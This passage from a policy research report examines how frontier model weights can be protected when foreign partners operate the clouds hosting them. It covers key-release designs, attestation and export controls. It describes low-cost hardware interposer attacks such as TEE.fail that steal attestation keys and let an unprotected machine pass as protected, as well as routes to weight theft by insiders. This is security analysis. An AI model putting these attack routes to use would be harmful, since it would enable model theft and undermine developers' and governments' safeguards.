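External keys are more useful when combined with protected memory. The partner's server loses the decrypted weights when it shuts down, so every restart needs another key release, and the developer's log shows how many copies have started and when. However, refusing to release a key does not stop a copy that is already running. To stop one, the developer would have to build the image to shut down after a period without contact.

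### What NVIDIA trusts each party with

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists the parties to such a deployment, what each is trusted to do, and what each must not receive. The second column below is an interpretation, since NVIDIA wrote the list for companies running models on their own premises.

| Party in NVIDIA's list | Equivalent in a partner-run cloud | Trusted for | Must not receive |
|---|---|---|---|
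| Model provider | Model developer | Defining the approved software | The customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs |
| Platform operator | Operating partner | Availability, correct launch and approved operation | Unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory |
| Enterprise data owner | Ministry or other customer | Deciding which data goes in and what the service logs | Unencrypted weights or model keys |
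| Confidential-computing software provider | Cloud vendor or a specialist company | Correct protection software, patches and enforcement of key release | Model keys in live use, unless it runs the key-release service |
| Key-release authority | Depends on the contract | Enforcing the release policy and auditing it | Administrator rights on the host or virtual machine, by default |

The companies that build applications on the model and the people who use them do not receive the weights either.

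NVIDIA trusts the platform operator to keep machines available because hardware can't force a company to keep them running. The partner can cut the power, block the network or refuse to launch the model, but none of these actions reveals the weights.

The list separates the key-release authority from the platform operator, but this produces two-party control only if they are different organisations. In NVIDIA's flow, the developer loads its keys into a key service on the customer's premises. In a partner-run cloud, that could mean a server that the partner's staff maintain in the partner's building. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* says the developer should control the policy for the model's key, but the strength of that policy is limited by how well the machine enforcing it is protected.

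NVIDIA also lists what the design does not protect against:

- a malicious software image from the developer
- flaws in the program that runs the model
- an application that logs users' questions
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service
- side channels, which are clues such as timing or memory traffic that leak information indirectly
- physical attack

The protection that hides the weights from the partner could also hide misconduct by the developer, whose software reads a ministry's questions in plain text inside a machine the partner cannot look into. This risk matters more to the ministry than to the developer. The partner can restrict the machine's network connections, but it also needs a way to check the software before starting it.

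### The Anthropic and Irregular design

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, covers that check in more detail. It sets out design principles but reports no test of a working system. Pattern Labs is an AI security company now called Irregular, and its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's 2024 report on securing weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls every machine and network outside the protected area, and that each party treats the others as potential thieves. Their paper discusses cloud providers in general, but these assumptions fit a partner under pressure from its government quite well.

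Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the program inside the protected machine to be a generic loader that fetches and decrypts a model, runs it and returns the answers. The loader contains no secrets, so every party can read its source code, and it should have no function that sends weights out. As with Google's updates to S3NS, the parties also need to know that the running program was built from the code they read. For this, Pattern Labs and Anthropic prefer a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces an identical file, so the copy each party compiles should match the running program. S3NS already inspects binaries from Google, and it could check a developer's image this way with less guesswork.

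NVIDIA is less demanding. It says the parties can usually agree on signed files and measured builds without unrestricted access to each other's source code, though high-assurance deployments may need a source review or an outside audit. Developers will probably prefer this, because the code that makes a model run quickly can be a trade secret. The stricter approach seems better justified for a government's sensitive data, at least for the code that handles keys and network connections.

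A partner might also keep a retired software image with a known flaw, run it again and use the flaw to get at the weights. The hardware would correctly report that an approved image was running, so the developer has to remove the old image's hash from the approved list as soon as it finds the flaw.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations for the key-release service. The hosting cloud's own key service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the developer's account there could grant themselves access with a simple policy edit, and the cloud provider's staff have physical and network access to the service. Running the service on the developer's own machine avoids both problems, but the developer must then secure the connection, protect the keys and check the evidence correctly. The paper describes the last two as hard engineering problems.

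The third place to keep the key is inside the protected machine, which generates it and never releases it. RAND effectively requires this at SL4 and SL5. Nobody can then get the key by editing a policy, not even the developer's own staff, but the key's security depends entirely on hardware in the partner's building. For a partner-run cloud, that loss outweighs the gain unless someone also guards the hardware against the partner.

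### Who controls the key and the approved list

A company that cannot see the key can still obtain the weights if it controls the list of approved software. It could add the hash of a program that writes the decrypted weights to a disk, then start that program, which would receive the key through the normal process. The table therefore lists control of the key-release service and control of the approved list as separate powers. It assumes that the partner stores the encrypted weights and that nobody has defeated the hardware protections.

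| Who holds the power | If it runs the key-release service | If it sets the approved software |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The partner cannot get the key, and the developer can refuse a start | The partner can run only what the developer has approved |
| Vendor | The vendor's staff could take the key but would need the encrypted weights from the partner | The vendor could approve a program that leaks, but the partner would have to run it |
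| Partner | The partner has both the key and the encrypted weights, so it has independent access | The partner can approve its own copying program, so it has independent access |
| Host-state agency | A bribed partner employee needs an accomplice at the agency, but the state can direct both | The same |

Giving both powers to the developer is the only choice that adds nobody who can reach the weights, because the developer already has them. The vendor is the next best holder. When the vendor is also the developer, as Google would be for its own models on S3NS, the two options are the same. A state agency answers to the same government as the partner, so a foreign developer may not see it as neutral, though a customer might.

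NVIDIA's reference implementation uses another company, Fortanix, for the attestation checks and the keys. A developer might prefer this to building a secure service itself. Staff at such a company would need the partner's cooperation to steal a model, because they would not have the encrypted weights. But the developer would have to vet another organisation, and NVIDIA's design does not protect against a dishonest administrator there.

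### Who signs the firmware

None of these parties signs the firmware, the low-level chip software that enforces the protection. NVIDIA's accelerators start only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and they also need an Intel or AMD processor with its own protection (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's protected virtual machines, lists AMD among the parties every user has to trust. The partner installs firmware but cannot write its own version, and the developer can only decide which versions its policy accepts.

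NVIDIA also remains involved in the checks. Its terms for confidential computing describe one service that publishes the known-good firmware values, another that reports whether NVIDIA's certificates are still valid, and a third that examines a device's evidence and returns a signed pass or fail. If the developer relies only on that third service's result, NVIDIA could in principle approve an unprotected device.

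All three chipmakers are American, so the United States is the only government that could order them directly to sign something harmful. No such order is publicly known, and one would matter mainly to developers outside the United States.

Firmware updates could also cause friction between the developer and a cautious partner. After a chipmaker fixes a serious flaw, the developer will want its policy to require the new version immediately. If the partner first holds the update in quarantine, as S3NS does with Google's updates, the model may not start until the tests finish. The developer must then either accept vulnerable firmware for a while or interrupt the service.

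### Cheap attacks on protected memory

In 2025, university researchers published three attacks on the processors this protection depends on. Each used an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and the motherboard. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, summarised the costs of the first two.

| Attack | Equipment cost | What it affected | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
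| WireTap | About $1,000 | Intel servers with older DDR4 memory | Keys that sign attestation evidence |
| Battering RAM | Under $50 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Protected memory on Intel; false evidence on AMD |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD servers with current DDR5 memory | Keys that sign attestation evidence on Intel; other secret keys on AMD |

These processors encrypt the same data at the same address the same way every time, so someone watching the memory traffic can recognise repeated values. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel's earlier protection for PCs avoided this weakness but supported only 512 MB of protected memory. Server chips support up to a terabyte and use the weaker method. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for watching memory traffic at around $170,000, but Chuang and Seto's team bought its parts second-hand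 and used simple soldering tools.

Stolen attestation keys are especially dangerous for model weights. Someone with one can sign evidence that an unprotected machine is protected, and a key-release service that accepts the evidence will send the model's decryption key to that machine. The thief doesn't have to touch the accelerator or copy terabytes out of a protected machine, because the encrypted weights are already in the partner's storage.

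Chuang and colleagues presented NVIDIA attestation evidence from another computer as their own and ran a language model application without protection while still passing the attestation check. They used software from Phala Network and did not steal a commercial model. The result does not prove that NVIDIA's own design would fail in the same way, but that design also depends on evidence from Intel or AMD processors, and it supports Intel generations that Intel lists as affected by TEE.fail.

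The chipmakers do not treat these attacks as flaws to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such physical attacks remain outside its scope. In its reply to the two earlier attacks, Intel said it did not plan to register a vulnerability. It recommended a stronger memory setting on newer processors against attacks like Battering RAM, and told users to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected. AMD also declined to release a fix in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its response to a report from a group including three of the Battering RAM researchers. SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue a fix for TEE.fail.

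NVIDIA has been less consistent about physical attacks. Two months before TEE.fail became public, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against interposers on memory and accelerator connections among NVIDIA's goals and excluded only "sophisticated physical attacks". NVIDIA's 2026 design excludes all physical attacks.

A fix is unlikely soon. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with a software update. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) calls waiting for hardware fixes unrealistic as of 2026.

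### Why the operator is the hardest case

The TEE.fail attack requires physical access to the server and control of its operating system. An outside thief would have to break into a guarded building and also hack the machine. At the partner, a technician and an administrator already have this access through their jobs, and in a small team one person might have both kinds. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, relays an account that the attack itself takes three minutes, although preparing the equipment takes far longer.

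The AMD primer acknowledges a difficulty, which is that the company that owns the hardware usually also runs the software on it. The protection is designed to work even if that company is untrustworthy as an administrator, but it depends on the same company not tampering with the chips. An American hyperscaler with a global reputation to lose may deserve that trust, and so may a partner, but the partner's government can order it to act against a foreign developer.

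Most proposed remedies guard against thieves other than the partner running the machines. Chuang and colleagues note that some users now check that a machine is in a known data centre, or accept only listed processors. AMD gives registered cloud companies signing keys that identify machines as theirs, and Intel lets an owner sign certificates for its own machines. Sakurai's prototype works with both makers' chips. The organisation that manages a machine signs the processor's unique identifier, and the verifier matches it with the attestation evidence, which adds about five milliseconds to a check.

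These methods stop someone who buys a server, attacks it at home and pretends that it belongs to S3NS. They don't stop S3NS's own staff, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who have physical access to the organisation's machines. They do help a developer limit the problem, because if the release policy accepts only listed processors, the developer needs to arrange cameras, locked racks and outside witnesses only for those machines, not the whole cloud. The developer also has to remove a processor from the list when the partner sells or scraps the server.

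In the earlier worked example, corrupted partner staff had a 20 per cent chance of defeating the hardware, and the risk was 34.5 per cent if the host state directed the partner. Because the equipment is so cheap, 20 per cent seems low for a partner with time and its government's backing. At 50 per cent, the risk rises to 59.1 per cent. Hardware protection on its own therefore does little against a determined host state, although it makes a single dishonest administrator much less dangerous.

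RAND saw this problem before the 2025 attacks. According to Jang's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, RAND requires confidential computing at SL4 to include protection against physical attack, and noted that existing accelerators lacked it. To compensate, someone other than the partner would have to control physical access to the machines. RAND has developed this idea further in its plan for a sealed inference facility.

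### Performance cost and frontier-scale systems

The protection is no longer too slow for ordinary use. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models with and without it on one machine with eight NVIDIA B200 accelerators. When the system was well configured, the protection slowed the models' output by about 1 to 3 per cent. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low figure, and they did not test whether the protection holds. They also left out the time needed for attestation and for starting the protected machine.

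Protection slows a model far more when it is set up carelessly, typically by 30 to 40 per cent. Each command that the processor sends to an accelerator takes about 12 microseconds longer because it crosses an encrypted channel. In a synthetic test that sent about 181 commands for each step of output, protection made every step 2.4 times slower. Recording the commands as a single batch cut the slowdown to 4 per cent. The other main source of delay is encrypting the traffic between accelerators, which slowed a model with 229 billion parameters by about 1.5 per cent on four accelerators and about 3 per cent on eight.

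Size is a more serious limit for the leading models. A protected machine can use at most eight accelerators from Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation before the current Rubin. Eight Blackwell B200s have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory in total, so a two-terabyte model would not fit unless the developer stored its weights less precisely. Larger deployments have to connect several machines. Asad and Grunseid describe this as structurally harder under this protection, but they did not measure it. Eight-chip machines from the older Hopper generation do not encrypt traffic between their accelerators.

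On NVIDIA's B300 systems, the developer also has to trust the partner's account of how the switches between accelerators are configured. *The Serialized Bridge*, a 2026 study of serving models on Blackwell accelerators, found that the host still runs the software that controls these switches. The attestation evidence cannot yet cover that software, its settings or the routes it sets up. Blackwell encrypts the traffic, so this gap does not give the partner access to the weights.

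NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* offers the protection on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin accelerators, and extends it to a full rack with the Vera Rubin NVL72, which connects 72 Rubin accelerators. That would remove much of the size limit. But NVIDIA's reference implementation lists only Hopper and Blackwell systems, and its validation example uses a smaller class of accelerator, with about 760 gigabytes of memory per server. It also notes that the standard packages of Ubuntu 24.04, a widely used operating system, lack parts the host needs, so operators have to add them or use a newer release.

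Developers that use other chips have fewer options. In Jang's survey of public documentation, which cites material up to December 2025, only NVIDIA's accelerators offered this protection on the chip itself, while Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium did not. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a fallback that extends the processor's protection to such a chip, but warn that it is not airtight because data travels unencrypted between the processor and the chip.

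## Which closed models have been placed in partner-run clouds, and on what conditions?

Google offers its closed Gemini models in data centres run by Cirrascale, an American company. For clouds with foreign operators, such as S3NS and Delos, the announcements describe plans but do not confirm that a closed model is running. Where developers place their closed models is weak evidence of what they think is safe. They know their own defences and would bear the loss if a copy leaked, but a model can be missing from a cloud for commercial reasons, because a regulator has yet to approve the service, or because the US government has restricted it.

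### Gemini and S3NS

In March 2026 S3NS did not offer Gemini on PREMI3NS, its separate cloud. Customers could rent NVIDIA H100 accelerators in groups of eight and run a model on them themselves. S3NS planned to add the core of Vertex AI, Google's platform for managing and serving models, in the second half of 2026. Patience was told that the catalogue would start with open models only and that Gemini would follow "at some point in the future".

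Google may have been holding Gemini back because S3NS could not offer any managed model until ANSSI had qualified the platform. Starting with open models also lets S3NS and ANSSI test the platform with weights that anyone can already download. Nothing in Patience's account suggests that Google was holding Gemini back to protect its weights.

PREMI3NS was not well equipped to protect a leading model's weights at that point. Google's virtual machines with encrypted memory were among the services still awaiting SecNumCloud qualification. Eight H100s also have only about 640 gigabytes of memory in total, so a two-terabyte model would have to be spread over several machines.

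Google has a commercial reason to add Gemini to the platform. Patience expects Gemini's availability to be the deciding factor for organisations that want a leading model under French control, and the French providers OVHcloud and Scaleway have no comparable managed AI platform with the same qualification. If ANSSI approves the platform and Gemini is still unavailable there, a security objection will be a more likely explanation than it is now.

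### Gemini in Cirrascale's data centres

Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud that runs on hardware outside Google's data centres. TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Brings Gemini On-Premises via Google Distributed Cloud* (2026), a republished press release from April, describes how public bodies and companies can use Gemini on such systems in Cirrascale's buildings. Cirrascale configures the hardware, tunes its performance and provides support. The system can run connected to outside networks or cut off from them ("air-gapped").

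The weights are in much the same position as in a partner-run cloud, because they sit in a building that Google does not run, near people it does not employ. The press release promises customers control over their data but contains nothing about how Google protects the weights from Cirrascale's staff.

Whatever the method is, it has to work differently at an air-gapped site, because a machine there cannot get authorization from a key service on Google's network each time it restarts. The key, or a device that can release it, must already be on site. Google also cannot monitor the logs in real time or withdraw the model remotely. The air-gapped version therefore gives Google the least control over its weights, although it best protects customers' secrets.

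Google evidently accepts some version of this risk with a company subject to American courts and police. Anthropic also serves its models through the clouds of three American companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These cases suggest that developers will let another company host their weights, but they are poor evidence that a developer would accept an operator whose own government might want a copy.

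### OpenAI for Germany

In September 2025 SAP and OpenAI announced "OpenAI for Germany", a service for public bodies and researchers that SAP's subsidiary Delos would run on Microsoft's Azure technology. According to The Decoder's *SAP and OpenAI plan to launch an AI platform*, SAP planned to launch the service in 2026 and to provide 4,000 graphics processors in Germany, with more if demand grew. The launch, the choice of models and the location of their weights are unconfirmed.

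Two arrangements would fit the announcement. Delos could store OpenAI's weights and answer requests on its own machines, in which case its administrators would be in the same position as those at S3NS. Or it could run only the surrounding applications and forward officials' questions to OpenAI's or Microsoft's machines outside Delos, in which case it would never hold the weights.

The number of processors suggests that at least some models will run in Germany, since forwarding requests needs hardly any. SAP's 4,000 processors could hold about 60 copies of a large model if each copy needed 64, the number Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3. But the models run there could be open ones, since OpenAI also publishes some open models, whose weights Delos would not need to keep secret.

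It is also unconfirmed whether Bleu, Core42 or 21Vianet serves a closed model from its own machines. Seeing a closed model in a cloud's catalogue would not settle where its weights are, though what is known of each cloud narrows the possibilities:

- **Bleu:** If its services are disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud, as Microsoft testified, Bleu could not forward requests there, and any Microsoft-supplied closed model would have to run on Bleu's machines.
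- **Core42's Azure cloud:** Microsoft may still administer the machines, so a closed model there could remain in American hands even though Core42 sells the service.
- **Core42's private cloud:** In the version with no outside connection, any model offered would have to be on site, with G42's staff running the machines.
- **21Vianet:** A closed American model on its machines would be in China, which is under a US arms embargo. Even the main exception to Washington's 2025 controls on weights excluded such countries.

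### The conditions on chips for the Gulf

Formal US conditions on hosting AI in the Gulf have mostly concerned chips. When Donald Trump visited the region in May 2025, his administration reportedly agreed to let the UAE buy the equivalent of 500,000 advanced NVIDIA chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, and the rest to American companies operating data centres on a very large campus in Abu Dhabi. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* noted that nobody had explained what role G42 would have in managing the chips it did not own.

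On those figures, American companies would get four chips for every one of G42's, but "American" could describe the company renting the chips or the company administering them. If G42 owned the cluster and rented parts of it to American firms, G42's staff might still have physical access to the servers. Just Security raised a related risk, that a national project could one day gather all the chips on the site.

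Anthropic publicly supported stricter controls at the time and called for chips to stay in democratic countries. That is closer to a security objection than anything Google or OpenAI is reported to have said about S3NS or Delos, but it concerned national policy rather than a particular cloud.

The Commerce Department gave the first large approvals in November 2025, authorising the export of 35,000 NVIDIA Blackwell processors to G42 in the UAE and Humain, a Saudi AI company, enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. It attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). Only a first batch had reached G42 by July 2026, when the department changed the rules for the UAE.

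The new rule, which the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out, kept the licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE but exempted three groups:

- **Emirati government agencies**, including the armed forces, though not state-owned companies or government contractors.
- **G42 and Core42**, until 6 April 2027. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply to keep their approval.
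- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries:** Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not on the list.

Other companies can apply to join. The commerce secretary, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser, must decide within 30 days, and considers each applicant's record and its ability to comply with export rules.

Just Security described the result as nearly unrestricted access for the Emirati government and G42, without the security conditions on earlier shipments. The rule is somewhat narrower, because unlisted companies still need licences and listed companies must still obey American bans on particular uses and users. But the criticism is sound for G42, because the government attached its conditions to licences, which G42 no longer needs. Just Security also warned that protecting weights from theft might become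 harder, because the US government would have less information and less legal authority in the Gulf. That concern applies more to an Emirati company than to Microsoft or OpenAI, which the US government can order directly.

The exemption for government agencies could also make it easier to use stolen weights. Running a stolen model takes powerful hardware, which the Emirati government can now buy without asking Washington. Saudi Arabia did not receive the same exemption, so Humain still needs licences, and Washington can still attach conditions to them.

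If G42 becomes an American company, reportedly with mostly American investors, the US government would gain direct authority over the operator, while the UAE would keep its authority over the site and the people working there. G42 would then be in the same position as an American company running its own site in Abu Dhabi.

### Which of these terms protect weights?

In November 2026 the Commerce Department added a rule on remote access to chips. The rule is meant to stop companies from evading restrictions by renting computing power in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.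 WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the requirement also applies to anyone who later holds the chips, including foreign data-centre operators that had no part in importing them.

The new control is among the end-use rules that the UAE exemptions do not override, so it should also bind G42. It restores some of the limits on Chinese customers that ended with G42's licences. But it does little to stop anyone running a stolen model, because the threshold is about 760 H100s' worth of computing power for such customers at one data centre or a group of linked ones, and a single copy of a leading model needs far less.

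G42's own framework also focuses on chips. G42 runs its American chips in its Regulated Technology Environment, which follows principles from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. It intends to add an assurance framework with a "common operating picture", a continuous record of where the chips are, who controls them and what they are used for. The plan includes channels for dealing with regulators but none for the developers whose models might run there. G42 hopes that other countries in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, will copy it.

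| Term | What it does for chips | What it does for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Reported split of 2025 | Reserves four-fifths of the UAE's allowance for US operators | Helps only if the US operator also administers the machines |
| Licence conditions of November 2025 | Require security measures and reports | May have protected servers holding weights, but the details are not public |
| UAE exemptions of July 2026 | Name who may receive chips without a licence | None directly |
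| Remote-access rule of November 2026 | Limits large-scale use by Chinese and other restricted companies | Very little |
| G42's Regulated Technology Environment | Controls access, screens staff and keeps logs | Guards against outsiders and some insiders, but G42 runs the controls |
| G42's planned assurance framework | Tracks location and use | Might reveal a stolen model running on G42's own chips |

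None of these terms, as published, mentions model weights. The staff checks and access controls would still help protect them, because a person who cannot enter the server room or log in to a machine cannot copy a model from it. But a regulator checking for smuggled chips would be satisfied if every chip were in its rack and no banned customer were using it, even if an authorised administrator had copied a model.

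### Are model weights an export?

The United States briefly had an export control specifically on model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips that also covered the most advanced closed models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, explains that the controls applied to the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. They also covered some models made abroad with American chips or equipment, but exempted open models.

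A broad exception let companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries send closed weights anywhere except countries under an arms embargo. An American developer could probably have used it to place a model at S3NS or Core42 without a licence. So even the strictest American rule on weights did not restrict a transfer merely because a foreign partner would operate the cloud.

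The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the rule stayed on the books, and companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the department formally removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, including category 4E091, the export classification for model weights.

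Developers therefore no longer face a control specifically on sending closed weights abroad. General restrictions still apply, such as those on military and intelligence users in countries of concern. The department can also write to a single company to require a licence, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

### The June 2026 order

On 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered every foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around the models' safeguards. Because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, it switched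 the models off for everyone.

The department cited two legal grounds, its power to impose temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and the risk that foreign military or intelligence services would obtain the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented and doubts parts of the legal case. The rules on military and intelligence users name specific countries, such as China and Russia, but the order covered foreigners from all countries.

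The order also treated using a model over the internet as receiving an export. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests its supporters thought the department lacked that power. The bill had not become law by November. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

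These objections are weaker when a developer sends the weights themselves to another country, because a file crosses the border. Even then, lawyers could dispute whether weights are legally "technology", which means information required to develop, produce or use another product. According to Mayer Brown, the letter did not specify that other product.

On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the order, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic announced that it could offer that model to a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June the department lifted the restrictions on both models. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future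 models.

Other companies' clouds also had to wait for Fable 5. When Anthropic restored the model on its own services on 1 July, it promised to bring it back to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says US Has Lifted Fable 5 AI Model Ban* (2026). At the government's request, OpenAI also limited its next release, GPT-5.6 Sol, to partners the administration had approved. A partner-run cloud could therefore lack the newest models even if their developers fully trusted its operator.

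### What such an order would mean for a partner's staff

S3NS's staff work in France, and presumably few are American. If a developer had placed weights with S3NS and then received an order like Anthropic's, the consequences would depend on what the department counted as an export.

Sending a new copy of the weights to S3NS would need a licence on almost any reading of the rules. If S3NS's administrators could read the weights, their access might count as a further release to foreigners. Confidential computing would help with this, because staff who cannot read the weights have arguably received nothing. It would not help with the broadest part of the June order, which covered even using the model. The ministry officials using it would also be foreign, so a service for the French state would have no permitted users.

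Hiring Americans to satisfy a US nationality rule would undermine the purpose of S3NS's cloud, because US authorities could pressure those employees personally to hand over customers' data.

The developer could ask for an exemption instead. The June letter is a partial precedent, since it covered the foreign employees of trusted partners. But the partners Anthropic could announce were American organisations, and it was still negotiating access for the foreign members of its cybersecurity programme when the Commerce Department lifted the order. A French operator would have been asking for more than the department is known to have granted.

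Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. A partner could check its administrators fairly easily because it already vets them. Anthropic had difficulty because it served a very large public whose nationality it did not know.

Copies already abroad would be harder to shut off. In June, Anthropic and three American cloud companies could simply stop the service. At S3NS, withholding the key would not stop a copy already running. S3NS would have to choose between sparing its supplier legal trouble and meeting its duty to keep a French public service working, and the French government might push it towards the second.

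The order also gave host states a stronger reason to want a copy of their own. *Sovereign by necessity* notes that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy, and concludes that the United States can withdraw a model within days, even from allies. A developer that holds the key can comply with such an order quickly, and a ministry that has been cut off once might not accept that arrangement again.

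Becoming an American company would not solve this for G42, because Core42's private cloud relies on cleared staff in the UAE, and those who are foreign nationals would remain so. The June order restricted Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it would probably have restricted Core42's as well.

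## Which divisions of custody do security specialists regard as an improvement?

Published advice on securing AI data centres is mostly written for sites that one company owns, runs and uses to train its own models. Few specialists have compared a US-run cluster with a partner-run one that holds the same weights. But their principles are specific enough to judge how well five ways of dividing custody would protect against four kinds of thief.

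The ratings in the table concern the weights, not customers' files. Ratings marked "RAND" restate RAND's claim about its own design, and the rest are inferences from what specialists recommend for other sites. A "third state" is a foreign government, such as China's, that works through the partner's staff, owners or suppliers.

| Arrangement | Criminal group | Corrupt partner employee | Host state | Third state, through the partner |
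|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firm runs the machines; host supplies land and power | Good: must breach the US firm | Good: no partner, though a local contractor could tamper with a server | Fair: can enter and order local staff, but head office may notice and react | Good: must recruit the US firm's people instead |
| Partner runs the machines; developer alone controls key release | Good: must defeat protected hardware or breach the developer | Fair: usually takes a technician and an administrator | Poor: can order both, in secret | Fair: must control both |
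| Vendor runs the machines; partner must approve each vendor access | Good: a stolen vendor login is not enough | Good: can wave a session through but has no login | Fair: much as at a US-run site | Good: also needs a vendor engineer |
| Partner runs everything under licence and holds the keys | Fair: must breach only the partner | Poor: one administrator may be enough | Poor: one order may be enough | Poor: one recruit may be enough |
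| Sealed facility that runs a finished model | Very good (RAND) | Good: little to log in to | Fair: can seize the building and attack the hardware at leisure | Very good (RAND) |

Most of the differences between these arrangements depend on who administers the machines. If the vendor does, a partner that can only refuse a session adds an obstacle and gains little access itself. If the partner does, the developer depends on hardware protection that the partner's staff are well placed to attack. A developer could also hold its own keys at a US-run site, so that safeguard alone is not a reason to bring in a partner.

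### The preference for an American operator

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It expects energy shortages and slow permitting to push many data centres outside the West, "where they will be especially vulnerable to attacks". Yusuf Mahmood gave Transformer a similar warning in an article about the fear that China would steal models trained overseas.

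Both judgements are about location, so they apply equally to a site that Microsoft runs in Abu Dhabi and one that G42 runs there. They matter less for France or Germany, which are clearly in the West.

The think tank IFP comes closer to comparing operators. It wants the US government to prioritise cloud services run by American firms, including services inside the buyer's country, when it exports AI to countries that are not close allies, partly because it considers such services typically more secure than hardware sales alone. A buyer of hardware runs the machines itself, so IFP is comparing American firms with host-country operators, not with partners on an American platform. The same reasoning probably favours a US firm over a licensee, whose staff also run the machines.

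American operators do not set a very high standard, though. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the task force behind the draft SL5 standard, informally estimated that most leading laboratories were then finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. IAPS thinks the data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states. It expects private firms to spend too little on security because they do not bear the full cost of a breach, and notes that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023.

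Brookings considers who operates a site, what work the site does, and how closely the host country's aims match those of the United States. It would ask which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and on what conditions. It is most concerned about sites that develop new models, including those that run models for research.

By that measure, answering a ministry's questions looks fairly safe, but the model weights used may be the same ones the developer's researchers use, and a thief would gain just as much from either copy. A developer sorting its risks by workload should therefore also consider which model it is sending abroad.

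Brookings also warns that host states can gain leverage over American companies because data centres are expensive to build and hard to relocate. The paper is about national dependence, but a host state could use the same leverage to change custody terms. A developer might keep its keys when it signs the contract, and the state might demand them once the developer depends on the site's revenue. Brookings planned further papers over the following nine months on the likelihood of different threats and policy options.

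### When the developer keeps the keys

Thiergart and colleagues do not discuss operating partners, but their draft standard supports the principle of leaving key release with the developer. The standard requires two authorised people for sensitive operations on protected weights. At least one must be a custodian, from the most heavily vetted of five staff tiers, and the system should enforce the rule by splitting keys or requiring several approvals. They argue that a private company cannot vet people as thoroughly as a government can, so security should never depend on one person's honesty.

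In a partner-run cloud, the obvious way to apply this rule is to require the developer's custodian to take part whenever a machine requests the key. The same standard's rule on physical access fits much less well. At least two authorised people must be in the protected area at all times, and anyone who isn't a custodian, including vendors, needs a custodian's escort and a log of what they do. The partner's technicians would therefore need an escort in their own building unless the developer vetted them to its own highest tier.

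In July 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft on the computing side of the problem, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026). It describes a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in which users, model owners and data centre operators each need protection from the others. It recommends confidential computing partly because this shields data from the operator, which supports the arrangement's main safeguard. But it leaves the building, the staff and the supply chain to a separate NIST effort, and a hostile partner would attack through its control of the building and staff.

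They also describe a less obvious weakness in ordinary servers. Each contains a management controller, a small processor that works independently of the operating system and lets an administrator restart the machine remotely, change how it starts up and install firmware. In a partner-run cloud, the partner would normally control these processors. The developer would then have to rely on attestation to reveal any change to the firmware, and someone with physical access may be able to forge that attestation.

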